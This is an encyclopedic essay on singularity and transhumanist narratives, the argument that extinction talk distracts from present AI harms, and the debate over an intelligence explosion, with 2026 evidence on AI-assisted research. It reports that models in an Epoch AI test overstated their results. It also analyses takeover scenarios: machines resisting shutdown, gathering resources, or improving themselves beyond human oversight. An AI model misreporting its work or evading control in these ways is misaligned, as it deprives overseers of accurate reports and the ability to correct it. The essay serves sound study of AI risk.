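# Singularity and transhumanist narratives in the debate over AI risk, and the critique that they displace present harms

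## What the singularity, transhumanism and the displacement critique claim

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Both ideas predate today's AI industry, and people who held them did much of the early work on the danger that advanced AI might pose to humanity as a whole. Some critics call these ideas bad science or a substitute for religion, and some think they suit the companies that build AI. Others make the displacement critique, the name used here for a family of claims that visions of a transformed future take attention, money or political effort from present problems. Since 2023 its usual form has been the distraction argument,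 that talk of human extinction through AI diverts effort from addressing the harm AI systems already do.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The phrase now names the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability. Good was hopeful but cautious. He thought the machine would be worth more to the world than any human genius, "although the sign is uncertain", since it might secure the future of the human race or make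 the race redundant.

The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled having with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. They discussed technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach a singularity in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted the remark but changed its meaning. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, our models of the future stop working, much as an animal has no model of what humans will do next.

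Computers were one of Vinge's four routes to that point. Large networks might also "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if that point came before 2005 or after 2030. His tone is far darker than Good's. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes and added that it might not be the scariest.

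In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period in the twenty-first century, rather than a single moment, when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on the acceleration of technology in general, claiming that the pace of technical change doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the pace of 2000, ten more at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years of progress at the old pace, close to the twenty thousand that Kurzweil expected the century to bring. He expected people to keep up by merging with their machines.

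Kurzweil explained the word "singularity" through the function *y* = 1/*x*, whose value grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. An exponential curve has no such point, because its value at any date is finite. Kurzweil granted this and said the growth will look like a rupture only to humans who have not enhanced themselves. That leaves the date of the Singularity somewhat arbitrary. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how Kurzweil's book arrives at 2045. On Kurzweil's figures, by the mid-2040s the computing capacity that industry makes each year will be a billion times that of all living human brains. AI Impacts could not see why a billion should be the threshold, since by the same calculation yearly production matches all living human brains in the early 2030s. The publisher of a later book by Kurzweil kept the 2045 date and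 described the Singularity as the time when people can connect their brains directly with AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was annoyed that people mixed these ideas together, so he separated them into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil belongs to the "accelerating change" school, Vinge to the "event horizon" school, and Good and Yudkowsky to the "intelligence explosion" school. The strong versions of these ideas contradict one another, though the modest versions are mutually supportive. For example, extending today's trend lines to 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman intelligence is predictable, which Vinge disputes, and that progress will keep to its old curve once machines do the research, which Good disputes.

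So an objection to one version may not apply to the others. If chips stopped getting cheaper, Kurzweil's date would no longer hold, but an argument about machines that design machines might survive. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, said that AI was probably a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not solve it.

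### Transhumanism from Huxley to the Extropians

The first use of the word "transhumanism" in something like its modern sense is disputed, as the reference site Critical Posthumanism notes, but most histories give a prominent place to the biologist Julian Huxley. His short 1957 essay *Transhumanism* proposed the name for a belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley wanted better education, a better social environment, the study of spiritual techniques, and a population policy that put the quality of people before their quantity. He foresaw an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man. Computers play no part in the essay.

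The movement that later took the name proposed different means. Max More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the term was coined independently for the movement, and that Huxley's use was discovered only years later. In 1990, More defined transhumanism as philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits through science and technology. Humanists, he writes, rely on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists also want to alter human biology and see human nature as one point on a path. Posthumans, further along that path, are beings (or civilisations of beings) whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. More imagines them free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, with stronger minds and more refined emotions.

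More's followers called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", a term coined as a loose opposite of entropy to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. Telepolis' *From Human to Posthuman* lists their early principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. By 2003, dynamic optimism had become "practical" optimism, and "open society" had replaced "spontaneous order". The group was small but well connected. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, reports that its magazine had several thousand subscribers before 1997 and lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil among its supporters.

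Transhumanism and belief in a singularity overlap considerably, but a person can hold either without the other. Max More denies that progress is inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, argues that superintelligence and similar technologies deserve serious attention even if they are unlikely to arrive soon, but that transhumanism does not depend on their feasibility. Someone can want longer lives and better memories without expecting an intelligence explosion. Vinge did expect superhuman intelligence, but admitted he wished it were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

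### Existential risk, present harms and framing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in a journal with transhumanist origins. Many people in recent debates use it for extinction alone. Under the wider definition, it might count as a catastrophe if humanity lived comfortably for ever but never developed much further, a view that few people who worry about extinction have endorsed. Not all transhumanists welcome the concept either. A commentator for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies found it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treats the upheaval that a superintelligence might bring as a threat to prevent and pays little attention to the opportunities it might create.

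Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and poor labour conditions. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to security footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about thirty hours. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make OpenAI's chatbot less toxic. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after fraudsters used AI to imitate the firm's finance chief and other colleagues on a video call.

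Faulty software accounts for only some present harms. In Detroit the software failed, but the police also chose to rely on it. The Hong Kong fraud succeeded because the technology worked well, and such fraud is likely to grow as AI improves. The Kenyan workers would have been paid just as badly if their labels had led to a perfect product.

Framing is the presentation of an issue so that some of its causes, risks and remedies stand out more than others. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used account of it in 1993. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, two reporters can frame the event differently without writing anything untrue. One can describe the chatbot as a defective product, and readers will think of lawsuits and consumer law. The other can treat the event as an early sign that engineers do not control what they build, and readers will think of research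 on control or limits on larger models. Framing matters to the displacement critique because the number of articles about AI can stay the same while the causes and remedies that readers take from them change.

### Three claims that people run together

A critic who says that AI risk is a transhumanist fantasy that distracts from real problems is making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that singularity and transhumanist visions shaped the discussion of AI risk. The second is that these visions are false or ill-founded. The third is that they draw attention away from present harms.

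A good deal of evidence supports the historical claim that transhumanists shaped the debate over AI risk, though they did not invent its central worry. The Philosophy for Life blog post *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* places Yudkowsky, Bostrom, More and Moravec on a single early mailing list of about a hundred people. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres go further and trace the pursuit of human-level AI to seven overlapping ideologies, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. But a shared mailing list shows only who knew whom, not where each argument began, and the central worry is older than the list. The timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

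Even if the historical claim were true in its strongest form, and every worry about AI takeover came from the Extropians, those worries could still be correct. Their origin is a reason to examine the premises closely and to consider what the people who hold them might want to be true, but the premises must then be judged like any others. Likewise, showing that a vision is nonsense doesn't show that it influenced anyone.

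A false forecast does not necessarily displace other concerns either, since everyone may ignore it. A sound warning can displace a great deal, just as a hospital fire alarm pulls nurses away from their patients whether or not there is a fire. A forecast can also have influence without displacing other concerns, if people who come to AI policy because of extinction stay to work on fraud. Nor does displacement depend on transhumanist origins. The fear of extinction could crowd out other concerns just as well if it had come down from Turing through computer scientists alone.

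Whether the visions are true affects how much is lost when they displace attention from present harms. Attention to a real and large danger provides some protection, so the argument is over how much attention to give it, whereas attention to an imaginary danger is wasted. This is probably why critics so often claim both that the visions are false and that they displace present harms. A critic who already thinks the visions absurd hardly needs to ask whether the diversion was worthwhile, and can easily forget to check whether it happened.

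### Three senses of displacement

"Displacement" can mean a fall in the amount of attention that present harms get, a fall in their share of all attention to AI, or a fall below the attention they would otherwise have received. Suppose total attention to AI rises from 100 units to 300 while the share going to present harms drops from 40% to 20%. Attention to present harms then rises from 40 units to 60, even though its share halves. A defender of the extinction warnings can correctly cite the rise in amount, and a critic can correctly cite the fall in share, without either addressing the other's claim.

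Neither figure shows whether the warnings took attention away from present harms. That depends on how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, and the example is compatible with very different answers. In the table, the share stays at 40% and only the total varies.

| Total attention without extinction talk | Units for present harms at 40% | Effect of the talk, given the 60 units observed |
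|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 units gained |
| 150 | 60 | none |
| 250 | 100 | 40 units lost |

In the top row, talk of extinction brought all the new attention to AI, and some of that attention went to present harms. In the bottom row, most of the growth in attention would have come anyway, perhaps because millions of people had started to use chatbots, and talk of extinction diverted a large part of it from present harms.

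This comparison with what would otherwise have happened matters most because the displacement critique is a claim about cause, and usually carries advice: talk less about extinction, and present harms will get more of the attention they deserve. The advice is good in the bottom row and bad in the top one, though the observed figures are identical. Where the total is fixed, as with a day's parliamentary time or a grant budget already voted, a smaller share does mean a smaller amount. Even then the time might otherwise have gone to tax reform, and present harms would have gained nothing from silence about extinction. (Whether 60 units is enough is a further question. If the harms themselves have tripled, a rise from 40 to 60 is poor comfort.)

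It is also the hardest sense to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Researchers can show extinction warnings to some people, chosen at random, and compare their later worries with those of people who didn't see them. This isolates the effect of the warnings, but it measures opinions over minutes or days rather than budgets over years. Researchers can also track news coverage, funding and legislation before and after a burst of warnings. These are the outcomes the critics care about, but the warnings of 2023 came within months of ChatGPT's release, so either could have caused a change in the trend.

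## The intelligence explosion argument and its critics

If talk of runaway AI draws attention away from present harms, it does more damage if runaway AI never arrives. The intelligence explosion matters most in judging whether it will, because the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from it.

### Good's argument and its gaps

Good had the idea by 1959, according to Muehlhauser's timeline, but the version people quote is from 1965. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any person, so it could start a chain of ever better machines. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat notes that people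 who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition.

The argument also needs a first ultraintelligent machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his incorrect forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that "survival", which the paper's first sentence said the machine would secure for man, should perhaps read "extinction". By then Good thought that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. He had changed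 his mind about how the explosion would end, but he seems to have still believed in the mechanism.

Two steps are missing from the intelligence explosion argument. A machine might design better machines than people can and still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if every machine improves on its maker, the improvements might shrink until they no longer matter.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

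The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the first step of the argument in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, and that greater intelligence brings greater skill at design. The machine can then design something more intelligent than any machine people could design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

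Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades. Each claim holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision to halt research, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. These timescales are cautious for this literature. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

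Chalmers argues that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Biological reproduction already makes human-level intelligence, but nobody can keep refining it to get geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't produce a cleverer brain either. With machine learning, though, engineers can improve the learning method and run it for longer. This part of the argument has aged well, since today's AI comes from machine learning.

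The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a machine more intelligent by some percentage is also better at designing intelligent machines by about the same percentage. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. Every machine in that series is better than its designer, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

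### A model of the dispute

A simple equation expresses much of the disagreement as a single number:

dI/dt = c·I^k

In the equation *dI/dt* = *cI*ᵏ, *I* is intelligence, *dI/dt* is its growth rate, *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* describes how strongly each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.5 a year, then with *k* = 0.5 the solution is (1 + *t*/4)², where *t* is time in years. With *k* = 1 it is e^(*t*/2), which is ordinary exponential growth. With *k* = 1.5 it is 1/(1 − *t*/4)², which grows without limit as *t* approaches four years.

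| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | diverges |

A thousandfold gain takes about 122 years with *k* = 0.5, about 14 years with *k* = 1, and less than four years with *k* = 1.5. But after one year the three curves are almost indistinguishable, so someone living through the early part of an explosion would have trouble telling which curve it was following.

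The proportionality thesis gives *k* = 1 if every generation of machines takes equally long to design the next. If the designers also run faster, the generations get shorter and *k* rises above 1. Chalmers quotes an early version of this idea from Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months. The intervals add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times in that period. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out. The infinite result shows only that the equation stops applying at some point. The dispute is over whether that point is just above the human level or far beyond it.

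Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar model, which the philosopher David Thorstad examines in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort put into a system divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, *k* is 1. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which in effect makes *k* equal to 2, so intelligence approaches infinity after eighteen months.

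All this assumes that one number can describe intelligence, and the value of *k* depends on how that number is defined. Replacing *I* in the middle column with its logarithm turns the explosive-looking curve into a straight line, even though the machines and dates stay the same. Chalmers admits that for almost any scale on which the argument works, there is another on which it fails, but he replies that the scale must fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

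Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not require general intelligence. It requires an ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with more still. Increasing that ability must also increase others that people care about, such as the ability to do science or win wars. This version is easier to test, because one can check whether AI systems that are better at AI research produce systems that are even better at it, and whether those systems are also better at anything else.

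### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth assumption, that intelligence will keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude. Fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population was 4 billion in 1975, and the United Nations expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth is so unusual that predicting it requires very strong evidence.

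Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by remarking that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

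Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by adding more people and money. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same decline, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

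This is a good objection to Bostrom, who had assumed that research effort stayed roughly constant when he used Moore's law to argue that machines get easier to improve. But it doesn't settle the value of *k*, because effort can grow faster than difficulty. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, so effort had to double about once for every five doublings of the transistor count. If better chips supplied research effort in proportion to their power, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and growth would accelerate even though good ideas were getting harder to find.

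Thorstad's argument therefore also depends on the claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. Thorstad cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

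The weakness here is again the choice of scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, which are designed so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds in a player's favour by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites opponents to supply a measure of performance that does grow exponentially, and says that nobody has offered a plausible one. One candidate now is the "time horizon" estimated by the AI evaluator METR, which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this used to double every seven months and that for recent models it doubles about every three and a half, or grows roughly tenfold a year. A ten-hour task may not be ten times as hard as a one-hour task, but the time horizon does meet Thorstad's request for a measure. It doesn't refute his claim about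 hardware, because researchers got this growth by using ever more computing power.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem, since the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. Training runs take time, as does building power stations and chip factories. If AI made nine-tenths of research work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go only ten times as fast. That limit would rule out the singularity as Thorstad defines it, but fitting a decade of AI research into a year would still be worrying. Chalmers similarly argues that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

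The bottlenecks are also hard to locate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. At least at that small scale, an AI that improved only model designs would have missed the larger source of progress, though one that could also prepare good data would not be held back in the same way.

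Physical limits will eventually end any intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think human brains are close to them, and he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, adds that computing depends on increasingly scarce elements. Shortages might limit the number of intelligent machines without stopping each one from becoming more capable, just as mature ecosystems can gain species that process more information while their total output stagnates.

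### The evidence of 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years after Good, none of the conditions for an intelligence explosion had appeared. According to the paper, no system had shown sustained self-improvement without human direction. People had conceived all the major design advances since 2023, and attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two. El Louadi also argued that costs were rising as returns fell, and that extinction warnings distracted from corporate power.

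Two of the paper's main pieces of evidence are weak. The first compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit, however fast they are improving at other things. The second is a smooth curve of falling "loss", the error a model makes in predicting text, which shows no sign of acceleration. El Louadi calculated this curve from the growth in computing power and an older formula linking computing power to loss, rather than measuring it, so it could not have shown any acceleration.

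A year later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the thirteen models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss, or prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) observed in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures contradict the belief that gains from pretraining had levelled off.

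One would expect this break in the trend if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but there is at least one more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the curve should flatten once the backlog runs out, whereas a self-feeding process should keep the curve steep or make it steeper. A few months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

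Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss figures depart from their trend while two broader capability indices do not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer output.

Capability can also rise while loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. So the doubt about whether one number can describe intelligence has become a practical problem for people who measure AI.

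Reinforcement learning may also account for earlier accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. An index that allows models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's would need a different cause, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. A single change in training that reached one company later than the other would explain both.

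More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But a company's progress also depends on how long experiments take and how much computing power it can buy.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. However, in an interview published on 29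 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, while the interview gives an executive's judgement. But the two statements are compatible. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so a steady trend may already include a good deal of that help.

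In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the ability that an intelligence explosion would need most by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent one. One task is a small sample, but the models mostly failed at the sort of work that El Louadi said only people had done.

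The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless shortened its forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast thus depends heavily on the size of this speedup, which is the quantity outsiders find hardest to check, and on its continued growth.

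On this record, El Louadi's claim that progress was levelling off has failed, but the claim that no system improves itself without people has held up much better. AI now helps make AI, so the loop Good described exists, though people still do important parts of the work. Nobody has measured how strong the loop is. Thorstad's warning against projecting a short burst of growth across many orders of magnitude applies to the figures of 2026 as much as to those of 1960.

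People may also decide to stop an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought this the most likely obstacle, ahead of any limit on intelligence. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and warned that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Such proposals assume that an explosion is plausible enough to be worth preventing, but if they succeeded, the forecast of one would turn out false.

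### AI risk without an explosion

Thorstad explains the role of the intelligence explosion in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic argument for AI catastrophe. One system improves so quickly that it gets far ahead of all rivals and gains powers that nobody can resist. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that a wide range of goals give a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. These two claims suggest that the system would use its powers badly. Without the explosion, they may still be true, but the argument no longer explains how one machine comes to dominate the world.

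Some philosophers and AI researchers, including Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, have therefore built arguments for catastrophe that do not depend on an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes the effort but thinks they have more to prove. He argues that slower progress gives rivals time to catch up and people time to react. A machine with ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and political influence, may be unable to destroy humanity, since even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be richer, better informed and better able to deal with it.

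The point about time has lost much of its force since Thorstad wrote. How soon machines match human experts and how fast they improve afterwards are different questions. If AI matched experts at most work by 2028 and then improved slowly for decades, there would be no singularity, but people alive now would still have to deal with powerful AI. Slower improvement would give people more time to react, but Good worried in 1998 that competing countries would not use it. The point about power is stronger, though it counts more against predictions that everyone will die than against the wider kind of existential risk, since people could permanently lose control of their future without being killed. Misuse is also a danger without an intelligence explosion, since a group could use AI to help make a dangerous pathogen even if the AI could not improve itself.

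Thorstad reports that belief in the singularity helped move charitable giving from global health towards preventing catastrophe from self-improving AI. If that belief is mistaken, some of this giving would be harder to justify, and work aimed specifically at a sudden takeover by one machine would lose most of its value. Research on making models honest, or on monitoring what they do, would remain useful at any pace of progress.

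Pueyo's scenario assumes a superintelligence that does exactly what its owners want, in an economy with few restraints on business. It doesn't require a sudden takeover or machines with the wrong goals. Firms grow by reinvesting what remains of their output after wages, taxes, wear on equipment and payments to investors. Competition favours firms that cut each of these costs, and extremely capable machines let them cut much further. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to investors disappear too, because firms that pay investors nothing outgrow those that pay them, so the rich are also at risk. If food and other essentials stay scarce while the rest of the economy grows rapidly, many people might not survive. Pueyo's remedy is redistribution and an economy that no longer depends on growth, which people concerned about today's labour conditions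 could support without believing in superintelligence.

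## How existential risk was first defined among transhumanists

The wider meaning of existential risk, which includes permanent losses that kill nobody, comes from the transhumanist Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A person can recover from a stolen car and a country can recover from a recession, while genocide destroys a people but not humanity. Existential risks threaten everyone and allow no recovery, because humanity either dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom excluded the world wars and the great epidemics from this category, calling them tragic for the people affected but, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

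### The four classes and the posthuman ideal

The definition does not specify what humanity's potential is. Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, named partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", make this clearer. The last column of the table shows how much of each class would still worry someone with no interest in becoming posthuman.

| Class | Definition | What remains without the posthuman ideal |
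|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | All of it |
| Crunches | Human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity | A collapse into permanent poverty, or a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow |
| Shrieks | Humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Permanent rule by one person, a small group or a machine with faulty goals |
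| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things people value | Competition that slowly drives out what people care about |

Of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, only "bangs" are defined without reference to posthumanity. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might switch off. In his example, someone asks the superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

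The ideal of posthumanity matters most in the category of risks Bostrom called "crunches". One of these, "technological arrest", happens if the step to posthumanity proves too difficult, even if nobody dies or suffers as a result. Bostrom therefore held that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, since failing to develop it is a disaster of this kind. He also raised, but did not resolve, the possibility that a good future must include most of the people alive when he wrote. In that case, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would have died first.

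Someone who rejects the ideal can drop both of these cases and keep most of the rest. If a few people controlled the first superintelligence and imposed their values on everyone else, it would matter little whether their subjects were enhanced. The critic mainly loses the reason for treating a comfortable standstill as comparable to extinction. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, so the practical programme would hardly change.

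*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The four classes of existential risk became human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The change is smaller than it looks, because a technologically mature civilisation could presumably settle space, redesign human biology and create superintelligent minds. Bostrom added that permanently ruling out such a redesign of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

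Under the revised definition, our species could also turn into something else without an existential catastrophe, because "humanity" in the 2013 paper means intelligent life that began on Earth. Bostrom wrote that such a change "might well be very desirable", depending on what our species became. Many people would fear it, and those attached to human beings as they are might count it as a loss.

### Counting future lives

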